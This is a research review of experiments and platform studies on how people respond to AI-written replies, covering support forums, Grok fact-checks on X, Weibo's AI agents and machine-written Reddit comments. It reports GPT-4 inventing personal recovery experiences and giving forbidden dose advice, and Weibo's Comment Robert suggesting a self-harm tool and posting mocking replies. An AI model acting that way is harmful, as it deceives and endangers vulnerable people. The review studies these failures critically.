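This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a choice and a rating measure different things. People rate a reply after reading it, but they choose a deck before reading anything, so they can go only on what they expect from each source and whether they want a person to have answered. Better wording can influence that choice only through their memory of earlier turns. Participants also rated only replies from the source they had just chosen, whereas an experiment that assigns replies gives machine replies to some people who wanted a person.

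The preference for humans was also mild. Participants chose the human 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were indifferent. In the second study, differences between participants accounted for only about 1% of the variation in choices, which means that people mostly switched between decks. Some were probably curious about the other one. However, the human replies arrived as quickly as the AI ones. In a quiet forum, the choice may be between an AI reply now and a human one the next day, and the task doesn't show how many people would wait.

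If people care who wrote a reply, they should value the effort behind it, and a chatbot makes none. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human, or may not have considered that writing takes it no effort. Perceived effort did matter more for human replies, which gives some support to the view that people care about the author. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a 1.09-point rise in feeling heard for human replies and a 0.72-point rise for AI replies.

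The human replies in these studies came from strangers. In many support forums, people want to hear from someone who has had the same problem, which is harder for a machine to offer. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, examined how well AI replies would fit into five Reddit forums for people recovering from opioid use. They listed the forums' norms using the written rules, a comparison of upvoted and downvoted comments, and 61 research articles. Then they had GPT-4 answer support-seeking posts from a set of 17,341, all written before ChatGPT was released, and had another model, Llama 3, judge whether each answer followed each norm.

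About 75% of the answers acknowledged the person's struggles or achievements, and 60% offered hope. But 35% gave prescriptive guidance, for example on doses, which the forums' rules forbid, and only 5% cited a source. About 40% gave the wrong kind of support, such as information when the person wanted sympathy. Three researchers with clinical expertise read 50 of the answers and noted that the sympathy was often a single phrase before a list of instructions.

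Members expect people who offer support to share their own experience, and about 30% of GPT-4's answers described invented experiences. One began, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", meaning the medication Suboxone. An AI can't follow this norm without lying, however well it writes, and if it doesn't lie, it leaves out part of what members come for. If that sentence were labeled as AI-written, it would seem colder, and readers would also know that the experience never happened.

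This explains why members might react badly but doesn't measure their reaction, because a model and experts judged the answers and no forum member read them. The GPT-4 release dates from 2023, and newer models might give fewer doses and invent less, but they still could not have recovered from an addiction.

### Opinions and expertise

Many people assume that machines are accurate and impartial. Communication researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. If readers apply it to chatbots, an AI label should raise their trust in a reply that depends on knowledge or fairness, but not in one that depends on feeling.

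In *Analysis of the changes in the attitude of the news comments*, Mogi, Yasuo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a set of news comments, some written by a language model, and varied whether participants knew about the model. A generated comment that imitated an expert's opinion ranked higher when participants knew a model had written it. Disclosure changed how reliable and informative comments seemed, but not how friendly or empathetic they seemed. The researchers worry that comments like this could steer readers towards an opinion without their noticing.

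The result counts against the view that people mark down machine authors, but less strongly than it seems to. A rank is relative, so the expert-style comment could have risen partly because participants thought less of the other generated comments once they knew about the model. Participants could also have doubted the comment when they thought a person wrote it, since anonymous commenters who sound like experts are often bluffing. Learning that the author is a language model at least explains how it knows so much.

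Nakano and colleagues, who also asked readers to judge the effect of disclosure, found close to the opposite. Readers trusted the writer of a descriptive text less after learning about the AI, mostly because they doubted the writer's expertise or credibility. The two results may be compatible, since Nakano's readers were judging a person who had used AI and Mogi's were judging a comment by the AI itself. Readers may value a chatbot's knowledge when the chatbot is commenting but think less of a person who relies on it. Nobody has compared the two situations directly.

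Other evidence goes against the heuristic more directly. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports an experiment on answers to popular questions, where the heuristic should work best. Participants read answers by a person or an AI, and half of them were told which it was. Overall they preferred the AI's answers, but the preference was significantly smaller when they knew the source. The experiments on comfort found the same pattern.

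Reactions to AI legal advice varied a good deal between forums. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI in their own legal disputes and classified the 4,993 comments from other people. Supportive comments outnumbered sceptical ones by 1.4 to 1 in technology forums such as r/ChatGPT, but in legal forums there were about seven sceptical comments for every supportive one.

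The legal ratio rests on only 30 comments, 26 sceptical and 4 supportive. The share of comments that discussed the substance of the case is more telling, at 66% in the legal forums and 11% in the technology forums. People who know some law seem to focus on whether the advice is right, and someone who can check a reply has less need to care who wrote it. But the two kinds of forum discussed different posts, which may explain some of the gap. The commenters were also responding to a person's account of using AI, and might react differently to a reply labelled as AI-written.

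Across all six forums, the ratio of supportive to sceptical comments rose from 0.77 in 2023 to 1.83 in 2025–26. People may be getting used to AI advice, or the rise may come from a few popular threads, since 20 of the 153 posts received more than four-fifths of the comments.

Most people who took the advice couldn't check it. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned any independent verification, such as asking a second model or a lawyer, though some users may have checked without saying so. Owens and colleagues argue that users relied on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. The style sometimes persuaded the other side too. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the relevant law. This supports the view that people judge the words, but it is troubling that they judged how the words sounded and not whether they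 were correct.

### Facts on request

Someone who tags Grok under a post on X has asked for a machine's answer, so they don't need to be told that AI wrote it. If a reply's purpose decides the reaction, AI authorship should hurt the reaction least in this case.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant on X, between February and September 2025. Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies covering all kinds of request. They found that 36.6% of the prompts asked for information, 12.5% were attempts to argue, such as asking who is right, and 9.9% were jokes.

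In that sample, 76.8% of users tagged Grok once and 1.46% tagged it five times or more. Repeat users were more likely to be arguing (18.6% of their requests, against 10.3% for one-time users) and less likely to be checking a claim. The sample covers less than three months, straight after Grok arrived in X's threads, so some one-time users were trying out a new feature, and some may have come back later.

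The median reply from Grok got only 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Grok usually answered within about three minutes, but the request typically came five hours after the thread began, when many readers had moved on. A typical answer therefore mainly serves the person who asked, rather than correcting the record for the public.

#### Why heavy use is not proof of trust

All this use doesn't show that people trust Grok. Someone can ask a question out of curiosity, or to see whether the bot will make an embarrassing mistake, and then ignore the answer. Bobek and colleagues say they did not measure how users perceive or trust the replies. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, notes that researchers know far less about public views of AI fact-checking than of human fact-checking.

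Some users tag the bot to mock a poster. They write "@grok is this true?" under a post to show publicly that they don't believe its author, and the bot's answer hardly matters. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". A language model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. That figure is rough because the same words can be sincere or sarcastic.

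Even sincere users don't always accept the answers they get. In one thread in *@GrokSet*, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. Grok's answer relied on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the user then asked Grok whether that agency was a reliable source.

There is some evidence that people treat Grok as a substitute for human fact-checking. X has Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. According to the publication Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper that requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the trend before it. This could be because people trust Grok or because it is more convenient, since it answers in minutes and a helpful note takes most of a day.

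#### Measured reactions to Grok's answers

Likes and replies are a rough measure of how people react. *@GrokSet* compared Grok's replies with human replies in the same threads, leaving out the post that started each thread, and found that Grok's got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. The paper suggests that people will question the bot but don't want to endorse it socially, because it has no identity or reputation and writes in a neutral tone.

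A simpler reason for the missing replies is that a good answer leaves nothing more to ask, as when someone wants to know what time a shop closes. The gap in likes is harder to explain that way, but it is small. Both gaps also combine the effects of Grok's words and its name, because nobody posted Grok's text under a human name for comparison.

The best evidence on belief comes from Renault and colleagues' experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in earlier studies. But when participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it. Perplexity's fact-checks did not divide them this way.

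Requests for fact-checks on X show a similar split. People who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and the reverse is true of people who ask Perplexity. Readers seem to have opinions about particular AI systems, much as they do about newspapers. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company and posts on his platform, so it is not surprising that its name has political associations, though the experiment can't show that Musk is the reason.

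This limits the machine heuristic, whose assumption that machines are impartial seems to hold more for "AI" in general than for a named system with a known owner. Hegemann showed Republicans invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Labels from an unnamed AI reduced engagement with the false ones, while labels from independent fact-checkers did not reliably do so. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than human checkers. The effects were modest, with fact-check labels of all kinds lowering engagement by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%. A 2020 study had found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, so AI's reputation among them may have improved.

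AI can lose its reputation for neutrality quickly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a single warning of political bias made a chatbot less persuasive. Readers therefore probably assume by default that a machine is neutral, rather than firmly believing it.

People have realistic expectations of how often Grok judges a questioned claim to be true. Wack and Warren had a survey firm ask 1,000 American adults about this in September 2026, and the median answer was between 45% and 54%. The actual figure, among posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, was 51.4%. The survey did not cover whether respondents would believe the verdict.

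Whether readers should believe Grok's verdicts is a separate question. In a first sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's public replies agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Later figures from the same researchers, cited by Wack and Warren, put the rates at 57.9% and 59.3% on 188 posts. Since fact-checkers also disagree about many of these claims, a reader who distrusts one of Grok's verdicts does not necessarily do so because an AI wrote it.

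### How much purpose explains

The purpose of a reply partly explains how people react to it. When a reply is meant to comfort, an AI label consistently makes it less comforting, and people who can choose tend to prefer a human. For policy arguments and fact-checks, labels have mostly made little difference to what people believe. These results roughly fit the second view for comfort and the first for information.

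The clearest exception is the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, where the AI label weakened factual arguments against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Purpose alone can't explain that result. If the earlier explanation about health is right, readers also care more about who wrote a reply when the subject affects them personally.

Replies in real threads also rarely have one purpose. In one post in the opioid-recovery forums, someone wrote "I'm just tired all the time" and asked how long this would last. GPT-4 answered the factual question by explaining how long withdrawal symptoms can persist, but the experts thought it had overlooked signs of distress. The poster may want sympathy while another reader wants the number of weeks, so an AI label on the reply could bother one of them and not the other.

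The comparison between purposes also relies on separate studies that used different models, measures and kinds of participant. Nakano and colleagues came closest to a direct test by showing readers the same disclosure on six kinds of writing, but all of the texts came from AI. A better experiment would use one forum post, such as the one about being tired, and have a person and a model each write a comforting reply and a factual reply. Each reader would see one of the four replies, labelled as human or AI, and the researchers would tell half of the readers to imagine they had written the post. This would show whether the label's effect depends on the reply's purpose, the reader's personal stake, or both.

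The table separates opinions from expert advice, because the evidence on the two differs so much.

| Purpose of the reply | Direction of the AI label's effect | Size | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | Negative | People felt 0.68 points less heard on a seven-point scale in the feeling-heard experiment. With honest labels, they chose a human 57% to 62% of the time in the studies by Wenger and colleagues. | Strong for single replies from strangers, with many experiments in agreement. Weak for support forums, where nobody has measured members' reactions. |
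| Opinion and argument | Close to zero on policy, negative in one study on health | About 0 to 1 point out of 100 on policy, and 5.9 points on COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Strong for policy, including a planned equivalence test. Thin for health, where the main study may have favoured the human label. |
| Expert advice and answers | Mixed | An expert-style comment rose in rank for Mogi and colleagues, while a preference for AI answers shrank in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*. The two results have no common scale. | Weak. The studies are few and they conflict. |
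| Facts on request | Little or no loss of belief for AI in general, but dependent on party when the label names Grok | AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones. | Moderate for belief in surveys. Nobody has measured trust among people reading Grok's answers in live threads. |

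## What people do when a machine replies to them on a real platform

Live platforms record whether people answer a reply, upvote it or come back, so researchers can measure acceptance among people who never signed up for a study. But researchers rarely decide who gets a machine reply, so they have to find a fair comparison afterwards.

The largest studies of this kind cover Weibo, where a tag or account name marks machine replies for users, and Reddit, where researchers have to identify machine-written comments themselves.

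### Followers who hear from an influencer's AI agent

The carrot juice exchange described earlier comes from *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, by Maggie Mengqing Zhang, Yang Gao and two colleagues. They studied 225 Weibo influencers who switched on the platform's AI agent in July or August 2024. The influencers could only turn the agent on or off. It chose which comments to answer, copied the influencer's style from past posts, and published its replies without anyone approving them. According to Levitt, it answered about 5% of comments.

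The researchers wanted to know whether an AI reply led a follower to comment more on the influencer's later posts. Comparing the same followers before and after a reply would mislead, because followers enter the data when they comment. Many were probably more interested than usual that day and would have commented less later anyway. Comparing followers who got a reply with those who didn't would also mislead if the first group was already more interested.

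Zhang and colleagues therefore used difference in differences, which compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, both groups comment on 0.30 posts a day at first. Afterwards, the followers with an AI reply comment on 0.35 posts a day and those without one on 0.25. The first group rose by 0.05 and the second fell by 0.05, so the method puts the effect of the reply at 0.10 posts a day. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without any AI replies. Nobody can check that directly, but commenting in the two groups moved in parallel during the 17 days before the reply.

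In the real data, an AI reply led followers to comment on about 0.1 more posts a day, a rise of about a third over the average of 0.29. The increase lasted around two weeks and then gradually shrank.

The system doesn't seem to have picked out the keenest followers. The researchers tried to predict which of 22,645 comments it would answer, but the commenter's past activity and popularity didn't help, nor did the comment's length, tone or relevance. Followers who got a reply did differ from those who didn't in how long after a post they had commented. When the researchers matched followers on this and other characteristics, the estimate rose to 0.16.

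Followers who saw others get replies might also have felt ignored and commented less, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers tested this with other comparison groups, including people who had commented in May 2024, before the agent existed, and the increase remained.

### Whether followers knew, and why they came back

To check whether people understood the "AI Agent" tag, the researchers showed an example to 300 Chinese survey participants, and 83% of them believed AI had written the reply with little or no involvement from the influencer.

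The other 17% probably can't explain the result. If they were the only people who responded to the replies, each would have had to comment on about 0.6 more posts a day, which is twice the average for the whole sample. But the survey asked people to look at one reply and say who wrote it, and followers scrolling through their notifications may have missed the tag more often.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to social presence, the sense that a particular person is there and paying attention. In their view, the agent acts as an extension of the influencer, and a good reply keeps up the relationship even though the follower knows that the influencer didn't write it. Followers commented more after replies that addressed what they had said and sounded like the influencer. Loyal fans responded more strongly. The effect was weaker for influencers who had commercial accounts or covered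 technology, and when many AI replies appeared under the same post.

The average reply took about 48 minutes. Gao told Levitt that an instant reply reveals that a machine wrote it, while a late one arrives after the conversation has moved on.

These patterns fit the explanation, but the relevance and style of the replies were not randomly assigned. A follower who writes something specific about a post is easier to answer well than one who writes "Good evening", and is probably more interested in the influencer. Some of the good replies may therefore have gone to people who would have come back anyway.

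A simpler explanation is that any reply sends a notification, which reminds the follower of the influencer. This could account for part of the increase, especially since many of the replies were poor. Human coders judged that 117 of 300 replies did not really address the comment. For example, when one follower asked what was in a gift pack, the agent wished them luck.

The strongest evidence for social presence comes from splitting the posts by who replied first:

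| Posts studied | Extra posts commented on per day, all followers | Extra posts commented on per day, matched followers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influencer never replied in person | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AI agent replied before the influencer | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Influencer replied before the AI agent | 0.05 | 0.02 |

An AI reply had no significant effect when the influencer had already replied to someone under the post. The researchers argue that the AI reply added little because followers had already seen the real person take part. If the notification alone had brought people back, an AI reply should have had an effect here too.

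However, the estimate for these posts is imprecise. The 95% interval for all followers runs from about −0.02 to 0.13, which includes the average effect of 0.1. Influencers who reply quickly in person may also differ from other influencers. Their followers may already expect an answer, or may see the AI as a poor substitute.

This is consistent with the finding that an AI label makes people feel less connected to whoever replied. Most of these followers would otherwise have received no reply, and a follower can prefer a reply from the agent to none even if they would rather hear from the influencer.

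### A bot that comments on ordinary users' posts

Comment Robert, Weibo's own bot, replies as itself rather than for a user, so it can't extend an existing relationship. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) studied what happened to posts after the bot, which they call CommentRobot, commented on them. Their main question was about the other people in the thread, who had not asked for the bot.

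*Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (INFORMS, 2025) describes an analysis of over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024. The study focused on people tagging an AI-powered bot for the first time. The bot could answer only about 40% of these requests, so the researchers could compare posts where it replied with posts where someone had asked but got no reply. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

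The bot replied far more often to people who simply asked for a comment than to people who asked a question or shared a feeling, and more often to less active users. The researchers adjusted for these differences. They also compared posts by the same user and again found more comments and likes on the ones the bot had answered.

Another check relied on crowding. When many people tagged the bot within about a minute, each had a lower chance of a reply for reasons unrelated to their post, which is somewhat like assigning replies at random. This check also pointed to a positive effect, but its estimate implies that a single bot comment raises the number of comments about 17-fold, which is not believable. Each extra request lowered a post's chance of a reply by only 0.04 percentage points, and such a weak influence tends to give erratic estimates. The check therefore supports the direction of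 the effect but is little help in estimating its size.

A post that asks the bot for a comment and gets none might also put people off. To rule out this explanation, the researchers collected 34,097 posts that mentioned the bot without tagging it. These posts also got more comments and likes when the bot commented.

#### The experiment with 348 users

Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 348 active Weibo users. Some participants saw posts without comments, some saw posts with a human comment, and some saw posts with a bot comment. They then rated how likely they were to like the post or comment on it. Both kinds of comment raised the ratings, with no significant difference between them.

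This experiment is the closest these studies come to directly comparing human and machine replies, but its evidence is weak for two reasons. With about 116 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than a third of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate preference for human comments. Participants also read a description of the bot, which explained that Weibo was using it to improve the posting experience. Ordinary users don't get this introduction.

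*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* attributes the bot's effect to both its identity and the quality of its comments. Comments worked better when they were relevant, offered an opinion or gave emotional support. Participants who said they would probably engage with a post often gave the same reasons. One wanted to ask the post's author whether the breakfast the bot had suggested was good.

#### Whom people talked to

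Mikhail Lysyakov, one of the researchers, told INFORMS that the extra engagement the bot attracted was often with other people in the discussion rather than with the bot. The bot seems to have helped people start talking to each other, at least on posts that would otherwise have been quiet.

This differs from the earlier experiment on AI-human hybrid conversations, where people replied to one another less when generic AI participants joined. This may be because Comment Robert left a comment under a post whose author had asked for a comment, while the AI participants in the experiment took part in the discussion and competed for people's attention. The bot's effect could also be different in threads that were already busy.

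After a bot commented on their posts, Weibo users wrote more posts involving the bot, but they did not post more in total. Platforms that introduce such bots to make quiet users talk would therefore be disappointed. Gao told Gies Business that Weibo should aim the bot at active users instead, since their posts gained more from its comments.

All of this concerns people who mentioned the bot, most of whom had asked it to comment, so it doesn't show how people react when the bot comments uninvited. Cheng reported in *Victims of Weibo's 'offensive' and 'terrifying' chatbot form coalition* that enough people objected to the bot's remarks to form a "Robert Victims Coalition".

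### Whether the effect wears off

If people answer a bot or return to an influencer because AI replies are new, the effect should fade as they get used to them. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on two later sets of data. In November and December 2024, a first AI reply led the original influencers' followers to comment on 0.03 more posts per day. Among followers of 91 influencers who adopted the agent in January or February 2025, the increase was 0.02. Both estimates are statistically significant, but about a quarter and a sixth of the original 0.1.

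The estimate may have fallen because the novelty faded, but the later samples also seem to average the effect over more days, which would shrink it anyway. The original analysis followed people for 17 days after the reply, roughly as long as the effect lasted. The published totals for the later samples work out to 61 and 59 daily records per follower, enough to cover each two-month period in full. If replies arrived evenly through the period, the longer averaging alone might halve the estimate.

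The followers were probably different as well. The November and December sample included only people who had never had an AI reply before. At a reply rate of 5%, someone who had already commented 40 times under an influencer's posts would have had an 87% chance of getting at least one, compared with about 10% for someone who had commented twice. The sample therefore left out many of the most frequent commenters. Those who remained commented less to begin with, so the same percentage rise would mean fewer extra posts.

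The posts and influencers changed too. The original sample included only posts from the day an influencer switched on the agent, while the later samples covered two months of posts. The 91 later adopters may also have had different audiences. As more influencers used the agent, its replies became less rare, which would weaken their effect, according to the researchers' results. That would be a real decline, but it is different from people growing bored with AI.

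A more direct test compared followers who received a second AI reply at least 5, 10 or 14 days after their first with people who never got one. In the following week, those who got a second reply commented on 0.6 to 0.7 more posts, or about 0.1 more a day, which is close to the original effect. The researchers take this as evidence that novelty doesn't explain the effect. But frequent commenters have more chances to get a second reply, and the analysis adjusted only for the previous week's commenting, so some of the difference may come from people who were more active all along.

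Comment Robert's effect also lasted beyond its first month. From 1 February to 13 March 2024, the gain in comments was about as large as in January, and the gain in likes was about two-thirds as large. This is still a short follow-up, since the bot began using a large language model only around the start of that year.

On X, by contrast, most people tagged Grok only once. This may be partly because the feature was new, but Bobek and colleagues suggest that people may also hold back because asking an AI in public could harm their reputation. An influencer's followers don't face this risk, because the AI replies without being asked.

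None of these studies follows the same people for longer than a few months. They show that the effect can last beyond the first few weeks, but not whether it persists after someone has received a hundred AI replies.

### Machine-written comments on Reddit

Unlike Weibo's users, who could see that a machine was replying, people on Reddit mostly have only the text to go by. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected comments from 51 popular subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. They kept comments of at least 250 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words, which left 9,032,003 of about 38 million.

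The researchers' detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to compare the words in a text with the words the model might have chosen instead. Text with unusually predictable wording probably came from a machine. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher. Such comments were rare, though they reached 8.5% of comments on r/teenagers in one month. About 2% of active users posted all of them. Forums on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had very few.

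The researchers measured engagement by each comment's score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes. They compared machine and human comments from the same subreddit and month whenever there were at least 50 of each, which gave 102 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments, each the same size as the set of machine comments, and counted a difference as real if it was significant in more than half of the samples.

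Machine comments did about as well as human ones in 76 of the 102 comparisons. They did better in 25 and worse in one, on r/worldnews in June 2023. The relationship advice forum had the most differences, in ten months. If you drew one machine comment and one human comment at random there, the machine comment would score higher 28 percentage points more often than the human one would.

#### What the detector misses

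La Cava and colleagues did not run an equivalence test on the 76 ties, so there may be modest differences in some of them. The 102 comparisons cover only about 6% of the 1,836 possible combinations of subreddit and month. The rest had too few machine comments to test, so the result describes the subreddits and months where machine text was most common.

Some of the text may not have come from a modern chatbot. The program flagged comments posted on r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed. The researchers read these and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attributed to older, cruder tools. Seven of the months in which machine comments did better come from this subreddit, and the earliest is April 2022.

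The strict threshold keeps false alarms low, but it catches only the most obviously machine-like comments and counts the rest as human. Lowering it from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated amount of machine text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested the same program on Reddit comments and found that GPT-4o was the only language model it could reliably detect. Comments written by other models, or drafted by a chatbot and edited by a person, could easily have been counted as human. They were probably too rare to distort the human average much. The larger problem is that the study can't show how well machine comments do when they are disguised.

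The length filter also leaves out one-line jokes and brief condolences, so the findings apply only to long answers, where a chatbot's fluency probably helps most.

Even among long comments, the machine's were longer, averaging 339 words in the support forums compared with 265 for human comments. The researchers matched comments only by subreddit and month, and acknowledge that they didn't account for topic or the author's popularity. A longer answer, or one posted early in a popular thread, may get more upvotes whoever wrote it.

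Machine text didn't have the same advantage in posts that start threads. Most comparisons of posts also showed no difference, but where there was one, machine text did worse slightly more often than better. Machine-written posts did worse on r/CryptoCurrency, r/writing and r/changemyview, and better on r/AITAH, where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers suggest that readers examine posts more closely than comments.

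#### A similar pattern on LinkedIn

Wu and colleagues compared LinkedIn posts by the same author, which removes differences in popularity between authors. Their program scored each post from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and each 0.1 rise in the score went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92% of this small advantage. Length alone explained 60%, and the smaller number of links in AI-assisted posts explained another 34%.

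Authors whose use of AI clearly rose over time received 5.6% more engagement per post, while those whose use fell lost 6.4%. That doesn't show that AI was the cause, because authors who become more ambitious may use more AI and also try harder in other ways. But there is no sign in the data that readers, on average, punish undisclosed AI text. Disclosure might change that, since Wu and colleagues cite a study in which labels on AI-generated content reduced engagement on TikTok. They name labels as a subject for future research.

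### Engagement without approval

People also reply to things they dislike. ProMarket describes a field experiment on Facebook that varied which comments people saw under a racial justice organisation's posts. Compared with showing no comments, showing comments that opposed the post raised reactions, comments and shares by roughly 45%, while showing supportive ones had little effect. The experiment was about comments in general, but it shows that a thread can grow because something in it annoys people.

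A study that only counts comments can be seriously misleading. On LinkedIn, posts that asked readers to comment, for example by typing a word to get a free guide, got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts but only about 8% more reactions. Readers were mostly doing what the author had asked. In the simulated discussions of *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, AI aids made comments longer, but participants' opinion of the discussion fell.

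The objection is weaker for some measures than for others. Reddit's score subtracts downvotes, so a comment that merely provoked people would not score well. The posts in the Comment Robert study gained likes as well as comments, which would be odd if the bot had mainly started arguments. But those likes went to the people who wrote the posts, so they show that the bot's presence didn't put readers off but don't show whether readers liked the bot.

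Irritation is a poor explanation for why the influencers' followers came back repeatedly over two weeks, but they may have had reasons unconnected with the AI. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a follower asks whether the influencer is running a giveaway. Someone hoping for a prize, or for a personal answer from the influencer, might take an AI reply as a sign that commenting gets results. The researchers asked their 300 survey participants who they thought had written the reply. Asking whether they would want another one would have helped to separate these motives.

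## The feelings that machine replies stir in a thread

Chatbots are usually polite, but it takes separate evidence to show that their replies are warmer than human ones, that readers feel warmer after reading them, and that the whole discussion becomes warmer. A bot's cheerful reply can annoy the person who gets it, and someone who enjoys a bot's reply can still insult the next person in the thread.

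### The Robert Victims Alliance

Weibo's AI bot, Comment Robert, began commenting on strangers' posts in December 2023. Some users were puzzled that a verified account with a large following had taken an interest in them, according to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement*, and a few objected that it was using their data. On 24 January 2024 Weibo apologised for offending people and causing confusion. It said it had introduced the bot to improve ordinary users' experience of posting and make them more active.

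Users collected the bot's strangest remarks on an account called the Robert Victims Alliance, which Cheng called a coalition. When one user wrote that their team leader was in heaven and added a candle, the bot asked "You too?" and said that its own family and colleagues were there as well. Another user wished everyone they loved a safe, healthy and happy Year of the Dragon. The bot replied that this was unlikely, then wished the user health and happiness. When someone wrote that they would be in their grave by the time anyone read their post, the bot answered "Good good good."

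Chen and colleagues collected about 4,100 submissions to the Alliance from 2024 and analysed 3,946 of them. A typical submission showed the user's original post, the bot's reply and the user's reaction. The researchers read 820 submissions, settled on six themes, and trained a program to sort the rest. The themes were relationships, daily life and identity, study and work, social events, fandom and entertainment, and sexuality and other sensitive topics. Most submissions concerned relationships, daily life, or study and work, so the bot had usually answered people writing about themselves.

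Some people thanked the bot or gave it affectionate nicknames such as "little radish head". Others were angry or disappointed because they found it sarcastic or insincere, or because it had misjudged their mood.

The researchers used software to score the sentiment of each part of an exchange from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Many people who posted something gloomy sounded more cheerful in their reaction to the bot. But some who posted something cheerful ended up angry or frustrated, whether the bot was supportive or dismissive.

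This doesn't show that the bot comforted anyone. Users wrote their reactions for a community that enjoys odd screenshots, and a sentiment score can't distinguish comfort from amusement. People who post when they feel low also tend to sound better the next time they write, even without a reply, and the study had no comparison group of unanswered posts.

The researchers also ran the bot's replies through Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic or insulting a text will seem. The average scores were low, so they read low-scoring replies that had upset people. In one case, a user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades, and an early version of the bot cheerfully suggested another tool for self-harm. Other users received repeated, exaggerated praise under ordinary posts and felt mocked. Chen and colleagues call this "covert toxicity", meaning harm that software misses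 because jokes, slang or a casual tone hide it.

#### Replies that felt like trolling

Sun and Fichman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Trolls?*, analysed 716 exchanges from the same community in which users thought the bot was trolling them. Its apparent tactics resembled those of human trolls, and the most common was derailing the conversation. The bot usually addressed individuals rather than groups, and its comments were far more often positive than negative in tone.

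Cheerful wording therefore did not stop people from feeling provoked. A chatbot may change the subject because it has misread the post, but to the person it replies to, this looks much like a human troll doing so on purpose.

#### Why neither study gives a rate

People submit striking cases and are unlikely to send in a screenshot of a bland "congratulations". Someone who was badly hurt may not want to share the exchange either. Neither study can therefore show how often the bot's replies offend or please people. Even the balance of funny and hurtful replies in the archive mostly reflects what contributors thought worth sharing. Chen and colleagues put the Alliance's membership at more than 390,000, but many members may simply enjoy the jokes.

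A larger collection has the opposite bias because it includes only people who tagged the bot themselves. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dataset of Interactions Between Weibo Users and Platform-Empowered LLM Agent*, gathered 557,645 interactions from 304,400 such people over 17 months. To estimate how common a feeling is, researchers would need to survey a random sample of people whose posts the bot had answered unprompted.

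It is also unclear how many of the Alliance's contributors the bot had approached unprompted. Around the time of its apology, Weibo said the bot would interact only with accounts that followed it. Users complained that blocking the bot only stopped the notifications, and that it could still comment on their posts.

Some of the unease was unrelated to rude replies. One user quoted by Global Voices wondered whether the bot might use their account to chat with their online friends after they died, without the friends noticing. Another expected that they wouldn't be able to tell real people from AI in future arguments. Like the participants who tried a writing assistant for mental health forums, these users worried about the other people in the thread as well as the bot.

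### Whether machine text is warmer

Machine text usually sounds warmer than human text. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written Reddit comments expressed more warmth than human ones, and Comment Robert's replies were mostly gentle and playful.

Weibo's AI summaries are another example, though they appear alongside a discussion rather than as replies in it. For a trending hashtag, Weibo's system selects some of the posts and summarizes them. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (2026) compares these two stages for 2,421 hashtags, using sentiment scores that typically run from −2 to 2.

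| Text | Average sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| All posts under the hashtag | 0.39 |
| Posts the system selected | 0.45 |
| AI summary | 1.04 |

Most of the rise comes from the writing, and only a small part from which posts the system selected. The researchers noticed that the system favoured verified accounts and those with many followers, which could explain why the selected posts were slightly more positive. They also point to the Chinese government's long-standing promotion of "positive energy" online, so summaries on other platforms may be less positive.

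The study has no human-written summaries for comparison, and a person condensing hundreds of angry posts into a paragraph might also remove much of the anger. A positive summary is also not necessarily warm, because it can report good news without showing concern for the reader.

Averages can also hide differences in how a bot writes to different people. In *When AI Joins the Thread*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2027) found that the style of Comment Robert's replies varied systematically with the user's gender.

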